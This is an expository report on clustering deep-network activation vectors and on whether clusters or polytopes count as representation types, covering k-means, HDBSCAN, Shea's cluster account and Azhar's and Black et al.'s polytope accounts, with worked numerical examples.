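# Clustering the activations of deep neural networks into representation types

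## Activation vectors, clustering and content

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The lists between input and output are the network's activations. They come without labels, so researchers who want to know what a trained network represents must find some order in them. One old and popular method is clustering, in which researchers collect the lists for many inputs, group those that lie close together, and treat each group as a single representation, for example of dogs or of past-tense verbs. Whether that last step is sound depends partly on the technical question of whether the groups exist and reappear when someone repeats the procedure, and partly on the philosophical question of what would make a group of lists represent anything.

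### Layers and the vectors they produce

The building block of a network is the unit, a loose analogue of a neuron. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sending unit with activation 1 and a connection of weight 0.02, which contributes 0.02 to the receiving unit's total. The receiving unit then puts its total through an activation function. In the simple networks that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes, this function might squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1, or output zero unless the total reaches a threshold. For a whole layer at once the rule is

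h = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list of numbers, W is a table of weights with one row per unit, b holds one constant per unit, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. A common choice for φ is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a layer of two units whose weight rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and whose constants are 0.5 and 0. For x = (2, 1) the totals are 1.5 and −1, so h = (1.5, 0).

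The width of a layer is its number of units, which is two here but often in the thousands. The depth of a network is its number of layers. Without the nonlinearity φ, extra layers would not let the network compute anything a single layer can't, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

The list h is an activation vector, which contains the output values of all the units in one layer for one input. It corresponds to a point in activation space, which has one axis for each unit in the layer. Neuroscientists picture brain activity in the same way. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat each neuron in a brain region as an axis and each pattern of activity as a point.

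Single units are much easier to inspect than whole activation vectors, but a network can represent a category as a pattern across many units. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text in the 1980s, is an early example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it developed two characteristic patterns of activity for consonants and vowels, each spread across all the units between input and output, rather than a separate unit for each category.

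Researchers usually collect one vector per image and layer from an image classifier, a network that assigns pictures to categories. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) did this for several classifiers in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, using about 12,000 training images for the larger ones. In a convolutional layer, the standard type for images, each unit produces a grid of values, one for each position in the picture. Before grouping the images, the team mostly averaged each grid into one number, because an animal is the same animal wherever it appears in the picture. They also divided each unit's values by the largest absolute value it reached, so that a unit ranging from 0 to 10 would not outweigh one ranging from 0 to 1. The way they summarized the grids affected the groups. Keeping only the maximum put pictures with an artificial white background in the same group as pictures that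 merely had bright areas, while keeping the mean and standard deviation put most of the white-background pictures in a separate group.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its layers contain more than the formula above, in particular a mechanism called attention that mixes information between tokens, but each layer still produces one fixed-length vector per token. Because of attention, the vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, took up to 500,000 tokens from film reviews and recorded 2,048 values for each.

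### Distance

Grouping by nearness needs a metric, a rule that gives the distance between two points. Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, set out the usual candidates. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance extended to any number of axes:

d(a, b) = √( (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)² )

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, a and b. It equals a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Subtracting it from 1 gives cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

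Euclidean distance and cosine distance can give different nearest points. For example, (1, 0) is closer to (1, 1) than (3, 3) is by Euclidean distance (1 against 2.83), but (3, 3) is closer by cosine distance (0 against 0.29) because it points in the same direction as (1, 1). Rescaling every vector to length 1 first removes this difference, but it assumes that a vector's length does not matter to what the network does with it, and neither formula can establish that.

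### Three families of clustering

In 1967 MacQueen, in *Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations*, gave the name k-means to a procedure that divides points into k groups with little spread inside each. In its usual form the aim is to make the following sum small:

J = Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The inner sum runs over the points x in group j, and μⱼ is the mean of that group. The user picks k and some starting means. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest mean, replaces each mean by the average of the points it has just received, and repeats these two steps until no point changes group. (MacQueen's own version shifts a mean after every single new point.)

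This example runs k-means with k = 2 on six points: A (1, 1), B (2, 1), C (3, 4), D (7, 6), E (8, 8) and F (9, 7). The means start at A and C, a poor choice because both lie at the same end of the data. The table gives the squared distance from each point to the two means in each pass, rounded to one decimal place.

| Point | Pass 1: means (1, 1) and (3, 4) | Pass 2: means (1.5, 1) and (6.75, 6.25) | Pass 3: means (2, 2) and (8, 7) |
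|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 13 | 0.3 and 60.6 | 2 and 85 |
| B | 1 and 10 | 0.3 and 50.1 | 1 and 72 |
| C | 13 and 0 | 11.3 and 19.1 | 5 and 34 |
| D | 61 and 20 | 55.3 and 0.1 | 41 and 2 |
| E | 98 and 41 | 91.3 and 4.6 | 72 and 1 |
| F | 100 and 45 | 92.3 and 5.6 | 74 and 1 |

Pass 1 puts A and B in one group and C, D, E and F in the other. The second group's mean then moves far to the upper right. C is now nearer to the first mean, so it joins the first group in pass 2. Nothing changes in pass 3, and the algorithm stops with {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. J has fallen from 30 after pass 1 to 12.

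J never increases as the algorithm runs, but it can still stop at a poor solution. In MacQueen's example, four points lie at the corners of a rectangle slightly longer than it is wide. From some initial positions, the two means settle at the midpoints of the long edges, so each group contains two corners that are far apart. If the sides are 3 and 2, J is 9, whereas grouping the near corners would give 4.

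J also cannot be used to choose k, because it falls as groups are added. The six points reach 4.5 with three groups and zero with six. A common remedy is to plot J against k, which gives an elbow curve, and look for the bend after which extra groups reduce J only slightly. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) used such a curve to choose 1,000 groups for token vectors and 50 for vectors that each summarise a whole input. MacQueen offered the method as an aid to an investigator with a great deal of data, and did not expect it to find "some unique, definitive grouping".

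Agglomerative clustering does not require choosing k in advance. Each point starts as its own group, and the two closest groups merge repeatedly until only one remains. The merges form a tree, called a dendrogram. For the six points, A and B merge at distance 1, E and F at 1.41, D joins E and F at 2.24, C joins A and B at 3.16, and the two remaining groups merge at 4.47. These heights use single linkage, which measures the distance between two groups by their closest members. Complete linkage uses the farthest members and puts the last merge at 10. The order of merges is the same here, but on real data the choice of linkage can change the groups. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (2025) lists this sensitivity among the main defects of this family of methods.

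A tree also has to be cut to produce groups. Cutting this one at height 4 gives {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, while cutting it at 3 leaves C alone. As *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) points out, the height of the cut has to come from outside the algorithm. The standard method is also hard to use on large datasets because it compares every pair of points, and 200,000 tokens make about 20 billion pairs. Yu and colleagues found that their agglomerative baseline needed 229 gigabytes of memory at 200,000 tokens and failed beyond that, whereas k-means clustered 500,000 tokens in about seven minutes.

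Once k or the cut is fixed, both families assign every point to a group, even points that belong in none. For example, adding a seventh point G at (20, 1) to the six changes the best grouping for k = 2. J is now lowest when G has its own group and the other six points share one, which merges the two original groups (103.5, against 147 for keeping those groups and adding G to the nearer one).

Density-based clustering looks instead for dense regions of points separated by sparser ones. The most widely used density-based method for activation vectors is HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise), which *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering* (McInnes and Healy, 2017) explains and speeds up. HDBSCAN first gives each point a core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is smaller where points are denser. Here k is a number of neighbours,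 not the number of groups. It then replaces the distance between two points with the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances, which moves points in sparse regions further from all the others. With k = 2, the distance between A and B increases from 1 to 3.61, because A's second-nearest neighbour is 3.61 away.

HDBSCAN builds a single-linkage tree from these new distances and prunes it. It treats any branch with fewer points than a minimum cluster size as points dropping out of the larger group. Among the remaining branches, it keeps those that persist over the widest range of densities. If the minimum size is three and the whole data set cannot count as a cluster, the seven points form the clusters {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and G is left as noise. Bäuerle and colleagues chose HDBSCAN because they did not know how many groups a layer would hold and they expected noise.

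McInnes and Healy distinguish clustering, which finds groups of points that belong together and may leave some points out, from partitioning, which assigns every point to a group even if the data have no real groups. By this distinction, k-means is a partitioning method. They also concede that intuitions about what makes a cluster are poorly defined and depend on context, which is why so many algorithms exist. In this report, a cluster is a set of points that are close to one another and far from other points, by a stated measure of distance.

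### Vehicle and content, type and instance

Nothing in the procedure so far concerns what a vector represents. Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defines representations as components inside a system whose function is to encode information about things outside the system, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Content also sets a standard of correctness. For example, if a classifier's internal state represents a dog but the picture shows a rug, the representation is incorrect.

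Research on neural networks often confuses a network's internal states with what they represent, because the word "feature" is used for both. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, collects examples from well-known papers in which features are sometimes things that weights connect inside the network and sometimes a dog's snout or the colour red. Distinguishing the two lets researchers ask separately what a network represents and which of its states represent it.

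The other distinction is between a type and its instances. The word "banana" contains three instances of one letter type, the letter a. The three may differ in ink or size and still be the same letter, because readers disregard those differences. Similarly, a thousand photographs of dogs give a thousand activation vectors at a given layer. Each vector is an instance, and hardly any two will match in every number. A representation type is a class of activation vectors that count as the same representation. Someone who says that the network represents dogs at that layer normally means a type.

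Some differences between activation vectors must matter to what is represented, or the network could not distinguish a dog from a rug, but not all of them can, or each photograph would have its own type and the network would have no representation of dogs in general. Clustering ignores some differences and keeps others, but a cluster is a representation type only if the differences within it don't change what is represented and the differences between it and other clusters do. Researchers often assume that clusters meet this condition. *Cluster Paths* (2025), for instance, clusters the activations at each layer and describes an input by the sequence of clusters it passes through, on the hypothesis that inputs with the same sequence go through the same intermediate concepts.

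Even a correct set of types would not establish what each type represents. Bäuerle and colleagues found groups in one classifier's final layer that should have been about the tench, a freshwater fish, but contained only pictures of people holding fish. Almost all the training pictures for the tench were of that sort. Such a group might represent the fish, the person holding it, or whatever the two have in common in a photograph, and its membership alone does not determine which.

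Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have given several accounts of which differences between activation vectors matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shea (2007) holds that content belongs to the regions where activation vectors cluster, so the important difference is which cluster a vector falls in. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) divides activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes, with borders where units cross their thresholds. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) focuses on how far a vector extends along particular directions. Researchers now look for this kind of structure with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, writing about brains, characterise a representation by the whole pattern of distances among its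 points. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network, and would judge each division by how well it serves the researcher's purpose.

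## The view that clusters carry content

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has made the fullest case that clusters are vehicles of content, first in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), and later in an article, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007). He worked with small networks that had one or a few hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and wanted to explain how they get their answers right. Trained networks often correctly classify examples that were not in their training data, so stored associations that fit the training examples cannot alone explain their success, as a sceptic might suggest they do.

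A network's connections, weights and activation function fix what it does with any input, so in one sense they explain its behavior completely. Shea finds this explanation too specific. Two networks with the same layout, trained on the same examples, usually end up with quite different weights because they started from different random values or were given the examples in a different order. An explanation that lists only weights cannot show what the two have in common, even if they succeed in the same way.

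### Four requirements on a vehicle

Shea identifies vehicles first and assigns content afterwards. He calls a scheme for telling vehicles apart a "syntax", but only in the thin sense that it sorts a network's states by how the network works and without mentioning what they represent. Nothing like grammar is implied. He sets four requirements:

- The scheme abstracts away from the weights and activation vectors of any one network.
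- It captures something in the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task.
- Other networks trained on the same task can share it.
- It helps to explain why the network also gets new inputs right.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, quotes nearly the same list from the 2007 article. The demands for abstraction and for a mechanism conflict, because vehicles described in very fine detail would exist in only one network, while vehicles described very loosely would have no bearing on how the network works.

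### The case against single units

The usual alternative treats each hidden unit as a vehicle. This is natural at the output layer, where the modeller assigns one property to each unit, such as one colour. Researchers often applied the same idea to hidden layers. They looked for what the inputs that activated a unit had in common, and read a whole activation vector as a mixture of these properties. Shea calls this the microfeatural assumption.

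Shea objects to the assumption that each hidden unit has its own content. A hidden unit tends to respond to many unrelated inputs, so its content becomes a long list of alternatives. Adding or removing one unit changes the content of every activation vector in the layer. The contents rarely match between networks that perform the same task, and they do not explain success on new inputs. A unit in an untrained network with random weights also responds to some inputs more than others, so it would have content before the network has learned anything, which he considers absurd. A defender could answer this last objection by making training a condition of having content, but the others would remain.

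In a later paper, *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea gives an example from a colour-classifying network built by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell. In one version, 96 input units encoded each colour patch as light readings at 12 wavelengths, with each reading scaled to a number from 0 to 255 and written as eight binary digits. A reading of 211, for example, becomes 11010011. Shea argues that a single digit makes sense only as part of the eight-digit number. The example works well for the last digit but less clearly for the first, which on its own indicates whether the reading is at least 128.

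The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore relied on the microfeatural assumption when they argued that hidden layers of different sizes cannot share contents. In their view, if units have contents, each extra unit adds a dimension of meaning. Shea replies that the objection fails if clusters, rather than units, carry content, because a layer of five units and a layer of ten can sort the same inputs into the same clusters.

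His own view depends on networks having nonlinear activation functions, as nearly all networks of interest do. Citing Paul Smolensky, he notes that one can transform the weights of a linear network so that only one hidden unit is active at a time, without changing what the network does. Representation by clusters would then be unnecessary.

### Finding the clusters

Shea's basic case is a feed-forward classifier, in which signals travel only from input to output. The modeller trains it until it classifies most of the training examples correctly, then freezes the weights. The modeller then presents the examples again, records the hidden-layer activation vector for each as a point, and discards the examples that the network still gets wrong. A group of the remaining points forms a cluster if its members are relatively close to one another and relatively far from the other points.

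"Relatively" means relative to the volume that the network's own points fill, so the range of the activations, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, does not matter. Shea does not require a particular clustering algorithm. According to Townsend, the 2007 article illustrates the idea with a layer of two hidden units, whose points form two widely separated groups.

Each output unit counts as its own cluster, because training pushes the network to activate one output unit at a time. The input layer does not have to contain clusters.

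Discarding misclassified examples keeps the clusters tied to what the network does well. But errors may be especially common among points that lie between groups, in which case removing them would make the gaps look cleaner than they are. Shea does not say much about this problem.

### Why nearness should matter

Shea's first argument is that nearby points receive similar treatment from the next layer. He gives it in words, but it is easy to follow in symbols. Suppose that two inputs produce the hidden-layer vectors h and h′, and that a unit in the next layer has weights w. The totals that this unit receives differ by

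w · (h − h′)

and the size of this difference is at most ‖w‖ ‖h − h′‖. Training has fixed w, so the totals become more alike as the two vectors get closer. With w = (2, −2) and no constant, for example, the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give totals of 1.6 and 1.2, while the more distant (0.1, 0.9) gives −1.6.

Distant points can also receive the same treatment. The vectors (1.7, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9) are both 1.13 away from (0.9, 0.1), yet the first gets the same total as (0.9, 0.1) and the second gets the opposite. Shea accepts that a network can draw distant points together, and it must do so somewhere if its inputs start out scattered. But this depends on the weights, whereas he holds that nearby points are treated similarly whatever the weights are. A network can therefore work towards its output groups by moving points closer together layer by layer. This is his answer to the worry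 that clusters are simply the structure that researchers find easiest to see.

"Whatever the weights" is too strong, because the limit on the difference depends on the size of w. Weights ten times larger would turn 1.6 and 1.2 into 16 and 12. So how close two points must be to count as alike varies between networks, and one has to measure an actual cluster to know whether its points are close enough.

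### New inputs in old clusters

If a network treats the activations in a cluster similarly, clusters would be a useful summary of its mechanism, but this would not make them representations. Shea has a second argument that they are representations, which starts from the network's success on new inputs.

A trained network correctly classifies inputs that differ from everything in its training set. At the hidden layer, these inputs often fall into clusters that the training examples formed, and Shea cites several modelling studies from 1987 to 2001 that observed this. In terms of clusters, the network does the same thing with the new inputs as with the old ones, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if this kept giving correct answers for no reason. Shea concludes that the new samples share a task-relevant property with the old samples in the cluster, and that the network uses the cluster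 to track that property. Explaining the network's success this way means treating the cluster as having content.

He claims this only for networks that meet all of these conditions, and he leaves it to experiment to find out how many do.

A critic could object that a new input may resemble some of the old ones at the input layer, and that this resemblance might explain the correct answer without appeal to content or to properties in the world. Shea could reply that resemblance at the input layer is often a poor guide to the right answer, since members of one class can be scattered there. His argument is therefore strongest for tasks in which the hidden layer groups inputs that were not close together at the input layer.

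Failures to generalise can also show what a network has learned to detect. Shea retells the story of a network that learned to tell photographs with camouflaged tanks from those without, but failed on a new batch. The tank pictures had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned to detect the light. Nobody published the experiment, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence. Shea also cites Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, who deleted the hidden units that contributed least to a network's performance and then retrained it. The retrained network generalised better. Shea suggests that this method works by encouraging clusters, although the improvement could have other causes.

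For a more direct test, Shea proposes altering the weights to subtract one cluster's component from every activation vector. If he is right about the clusters, the network should do no better than chance on samples from that cluster, while its performance on other samples should be largely unaffected. Where a vector combines several components, the network should respond as if one were missing. Something it had treated as hairy, a pet and docile, for example, should now be treated as only hairy and a pet.

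### What a cluster represents

Under Shea's rule, a property must meet three conditions to be the content of a cluster. It must be common to the samples in the cluster, distinguish them from samples in the layer's other clusters, and be causally or constitutively relevant to whether a sample has the properties that the output layer represents. When an input activates the cluster, the network represents that input as having the property. The content is a complete claim, roughly "this one is a vowel", although the cluster has no separate parts that stand for "this one" and "vowel".

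The relevance requirement excludes some contrived properties. If one cluster contains only red samples and another only blue ones, every sample in the first is also "red or blue or green or yellow", and every sample in the second is also "red or blue or green or purple". Shea rules out such properties because they do not figure in causal laws. He assumes that some properties are more natural than others and leaves the defence of that assumption to metaphysics.

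Under this rule, a network misrepresents a new input at the hidden layer if the input is a consonant but falls in the vowel cluster. The output will usually be wrong too, though the network may reach the right one by luck. A network may also correctly place an input among the vowels and then choose the wrong vowel.

The content of hidden clusters depends on the content of the outputs, which in these networks comes from the modeller's intentions. According to Townsend, the rule in the 2007 article is meant only to describe what content a cluster has, not to explain what gives the cluster that content. Shea later applied his own theory, infotel semantics, to such clusters. Under this theory, an internal state's content is determined by whichever of its correlations explains why training made the system behave as it does.

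The classifier that grouped pictures of people holding tench shows how much a cluster's content depends on the network's outputs. Whether a fish is a tench doesn't depend on the hands holding it, so under Shea's rule the cluster seems to represent the fish rather than the person, even if the network relies on the hands. But a network that relies on the hands would probably fail on a tench in a pond, as the tank detector failed on its new photographs, and it might then not meet Shea's conditions for representing the fish.

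### The modest and the radical version

Shea offers two versions of the proposal. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the activation vectors at the centres of the clusters. Every other activation vector is a combination of these centres and takes its content from them. For instance, with centres at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the vector (0.8, 0.2) is 0.875 of the first plus 0.125 of the second. Each distinct activation vector is still a distinct vehicle, as under the microfeatural assumption, but the basic elements are now patterns across the whole layer.

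In the radical version, all the activation vectors in a cluster count as the same vehicle. Shea compares this with a digital computer, in which any voltage between 0 and, say, 1.4 volts counts as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1. A description of the program never mentions the exact voltages. Similarly, one could describe a network as turning inputs into clusters and clusters into outputs, without mentioning any activation vector. Only this version makes a cluster a representation type. Shea considers it the more powerful of the two, but says the modest version is enough for his arguments.

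He concedes that the comparison with voltages is inexact. If the next layer responds to where a vector lies within its cluster, then a description that ignores position leaves out something the network uses. He therefore allows several levels of description, with finer distinctions inside a cluster at lower levels. At a higher level, clusters for dogs and cats might together form a larger cluster for mammals. This preserves the radical version but makes it less simple, because two vectors may now be the same representation at one level and different representations at another.

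The modest version has its own difficulty, since many different sets of basic vectors can generate the same points. Shea recognises this when discussing principal components, the directions along which a set of points varies most. He requires most of the basic components to correspond to regions that clusters occupy. Otherwise, the choice among the sets would be arbitrary.

### NETtalk, Elman's networks and other early evidence

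Shea's leading example is NETtalk, a pronunciation network from the 1980s. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained it to output phonemes (the distinct sounds of speech), then grouped its hidden-layer points by agglomerative clustering. The resulting tree divided mainly into vowels and consonants, and its smaller branches matched finer phonetic types. According to Shea, the hidden layer contained no relevant clusters before training.

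The modellers trained the network to output phonemes, not to separate vowels from consonants, so Shea treats the vowel and consonant clusters as an intermediate step that the network learned on its own. This step is natural because every phoneme is either a vowel or a consonant. The tree shows that nearness in the hidden layer follows a distinction that matters to pronunciation, but it does not by itself establish a gap between vowels and consonants, because agglomerative methods produce a tree from any data, including evenly spread points.

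Jeffrey Elman's networks provide a more striking case, because their inputs carried no information about word categories. In work published in 1990, he trained simple recurrent networks, which feed their previous hidden-layer state back in along with the next input, to predict the next word in a text. Each word was represented by an arbitrary binary code. Cluster analysis nevertheless showed that the hidden layer had separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for humans from words for animals. The network must have learned these categories from how the words were used.

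Elman's later work fits the proposal less neatly. To explain how a recurrent network handled grammatical sentences, he described its path through activation space using principal components. Shea responds by widening the account to include processes, such as movement towards a stable state. He says these processes are the vehicles in networks whose state changes over time, and clusters are their counterpart in static networks. He keeps the idea that vehicles abstract away from individual activation vectors but gives up the claim that every vehicle is a group of nearby points.

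An experiment by Laakso and Cottrell bears on whether different networks can share vehicles. They trained networks with between 1 and 10 hidden units to sort 627 colour samples into five colours, then ranked all pairs of samples by their distance in each hidden layer. The rankings were very similar across networks with at least three hidden units, even when the networks encoded their inputs differently. Shea takes this as evidence that networks of different sizes can form the same clusters. He notes, however, that the test does not measure clustering directly, so two networks could have matching distances without having any clusters. He also cites work by Michael Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task arranged the same samples quite differently.

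### Deep networks

In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Shea applies the account to deep networks, citing his 2007 article. A deep image classifier maps one set of pictures to the output "train" and another to "cherry" through many hidden layers. Shea locates its representations in the patterns of activation across each layer rather than in single units. The units all follow the same simple rule, but he finds few common rules at the level of whole patterns. How the network should treat pictures of trains has almost no bearing on how it should treat pictures of cherries, so each step works only because of the particular contents involved.

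In the same paper, Shea writes that in many parts of activation space, small differences at the input to a step lead to large differences at its output, because the training examples require them. This is in tension with the argument from nearness. The two claims are compatible if the small differences with large effects fall between clusters, and those within a cluster have little effect. But then nearness alone does not ensure that the network treats activations similarly, and the borders of the clusters have to lie where the network's responses change.

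### Gaps, distances and borders

In the radical version, an activation vector either belongs to a representation type or doesn't, whereas nearness is a matter of degree. If activation vectors were spread evenly along a line, any border between types would separate two neighbours that were as close together as neighbours on the same side, and the next layer would process them just as similarly. The argument from nearness therefore supports types only if there are real gaps between groups of vectors. Shea presents these gaps as an empirical finding about trained networks, whose points "often fall into relatively discrete clusters".

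The account also needs a metric that reflects what the network does. In the example with weights (2, −2), moving from (0.9, 0.1) to (1.7, 0.9) covers a distance of 1.13 and leaves the next unit's total unchanged, while moving to (0.5, 0.5) covers only 0.57 and reduces the total from 1.6 to 0. To address this problem, Shea suggested a refinement he calls processing topography analysis. For each point in activation space, the researcher measures how much a small movement changes the next layer's response. Places where the change exceeds a threshold become borders, and the researcher adjusts the threshold until it yields a reasonable number of regions. Clusters that share a region may then merge, and clusters that straddle a border may split. Shea left the method for others to test, and he would also let the simplicity of the resulting contents influence the final division.

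Finally, the borders between clusters must be clear enough for the purpose. Shea allows that they may be vague and that researchers may disagree about the number of clusters in a layer. He thinks this is harmless as long as the central cases are clear, and he expects practice to settle many of the others. In a computer, vagueness is harmless because engineers design circuits to keep voltages well away from the threshold. Network training includes no such precaution. If only a few activation vectors lie near a border, the content is uncertain for only a few inputs, but if many do, what the network represents will often depend on where the researcher drew it.

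## The view that polytopes carry content

On Shea's account, the researcher must decide where one cluster ends and the next begins. In a rival proposal, the network's own thresholds set the borders, dividing activation space into polytopes. Two activation vectors count as the same representation if no border separates them, even if they are far apart. The regions depend on whether one uses the thresholds of the output units or the hidden units, and both versions have defenders.

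### Regions drawn by output thresholds

Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, uses the output thresholds. In the simplest case, which Townsend sets out in detail, two hidden units feed one output unit that computes

y = tanh(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An output above an upper threshold signals one class of input, an output below a lower threshold signals the other, and anything in between signals neither. Because tanh always rises with its input, each threshold corresponds to a straight line in the hidden layer's activation space. With weights of 2 and 3, a constant of 0.3 and both thresholds at zero, the line is 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0. The vectors (0, −0.05) and (0, −0.15) are only 0.1 apart but lie on opposite sides of it, while (0, −0.05) and (0.9, 0.9) are 1.31 apart and lie on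 the same side. The border exists whether or not the data have a gap there. Further output units add further lines, which divide the space into more regions.

Azhar assigns content to these regions with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. For input classes x₁, x₂, … and regions y₁, y₂, … it is

I(X; Y) = Σₙ Σₘ p(xₙ, yₘ) log₂ [ p(xₙ, yₘ) / ( p(xₙ) p(yₘ) ) ]

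Here p(xₙ, yₘ) is the share of all inputs that belong to class n and land in region m. Each pair of class and region contributes one term, which is positive if the two occur together more often than they would by chance. The content of a region is that a certain class of input has occurred, namely the class with the largest term for that region.

Azhar's example has ten inputs from two classes. One input from class 2 lands on the wrong side of the border, so the network misclassifies it. Suppose that each class has five members. The terms are then:

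| Region | Inputs in it | Term for class 1 | Term for class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | five of class 1, one of class 2 | 0.5 log₂(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.37 | 0.1 log₂(0.1 / 0.3) = −0.16 |
| 2 | four of class 2 | 0 | 0.4 log₂(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.40 |

Region 1 therefore represents class 1, and region 2 represents class 2. The terms add up to 0.61 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect separation. The stray input activates region 1, so the network misrepresents it as class 1.

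Simple causal theories of content have trouble explaining this kind of error. If a state represents whatever causes it, region 1 represents "class 1 or class 2", and the stray input is not a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Azhar claims to solve it. In the example, "class 1 or class 2" covers every input, so its term for region 1 is 0.6 log₂(0.6 / 0.6) = 0. The term for class 1 is much larger, so region 1 is assigned the content "class 1".

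However, a narrower disjunction, "class 1 or that one stray input", scores higher than class 1. It contains exactly the six inputs in region 1, so its term is 0.6 log₂(0.6 / 0.36) = 0.44, compared with 0.37 for class 1. No class can score higher for a region than the class of exactly the inputs that land there. The formula therefore gives the intended answer only if contrived classes are excluded from the candidates, and Azhar's candidates are the classes that the modeller trained the network to distinguish. Shea's rule had the same problem with contrived properties.

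According to Townsend, Azhar applied the method to three sets of networks with different architectures, and it assigned content even where some inputs were misclassified. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) later showed that minimising the average cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, implies maximising the mutual information between the categories and the activity just before the decision layer. This suggests that mutual information is a reasonable quantity to use, but the result concerns the activity of the whole layer, so it does not favour any particular way of dividing it into regions.

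The main limitation of Azhar's regions is that they reflect only distinctions in the output. In NETtalk, the output thresholds would give regions for combinations of output features, but they would not single out the split between vowels and consonants that Shea regards as an intermediate step. The regions also reveal little about how the network reaches its answer, which Shea requires a vehicle to help explain.

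### Regions drawn by hidden units

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, by Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues, looks for the borders inside the network. A ReLU unit is off when its total input is negative and on when it is positive. As long as no unit switches, the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, which researchers in this field loosely call linear.

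The two-unit layer from the start of this report, with weight rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and constants 0.5 and 0, has three such regions:

| First unit | Second unit | Where | Output of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | (x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, 0) |
| on | on | x₁ − x₂ between −0.5 and 0 | (x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, x₂ − x₁) |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ ≤ −0.5 | (0, x₂ − x₁) |

The fourth pattern, with both units off, never occurs. Black and colleagues write each pattern as a string of ones and zeros, which they call a spline code. A code can cover one layer or several. Units in later layers add borders that bend where they cross earlier ones, so including more layers divides the same activation space into finer regions. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that inputs sharing a complete pattern always form a single convex polytope, a region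 without dents or holes.

The same linear function applies to every vector in one of these regions, but the vectors can lead to different answers. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 0.9) both turn the first unit on and the second off, with first-unit activations of 1.5 and 0.6. A threshold at 1 in the next layer would separate them. A region can therefore contain vectors for both dogs and cats, unless the code includes the thresholds that decide the answer. By contrast, all the vectors in one of Azhar's regions lead to the same answer, though possibly through different linear functions.

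The case for linking polytopes to content therefore depends on similarity between neighbours. Two polytopes that share a border differ in the state of one unit, so their linear functions differ only by what passes through that unit, which is little unless its weights are unusually large. For this reason, Sharkey points out, the functions in the many polytopes cannot be arbitrary. A network can treat two inputs alike by sending them to nearby polytopes. Black and colleagues accordingly suggest that the basic unit of meaning is a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar functions rather than a single polytope.

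### Counting the regions

Single polytopes are far too numerous to serve as representation types. A layer of n ReLU units has 2ⁿ conceivable on/off patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 units, so every photograph of a dog could have its own pattern.

Many of these patterns are impossible when the input has few dimensions. For example, 100 straight lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions. However, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) showed that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

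Real networks do not come close to that ceiling. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that networks with random starting weights have, on average, no more patterns than the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension. This bound does not depend on depth. For 1,000 units and two input dimensions, it is about a million, ignoring constants. In their experiments, the bound remained a good guide during training, even when the task was to memorise data, which should increase the number of patterns.

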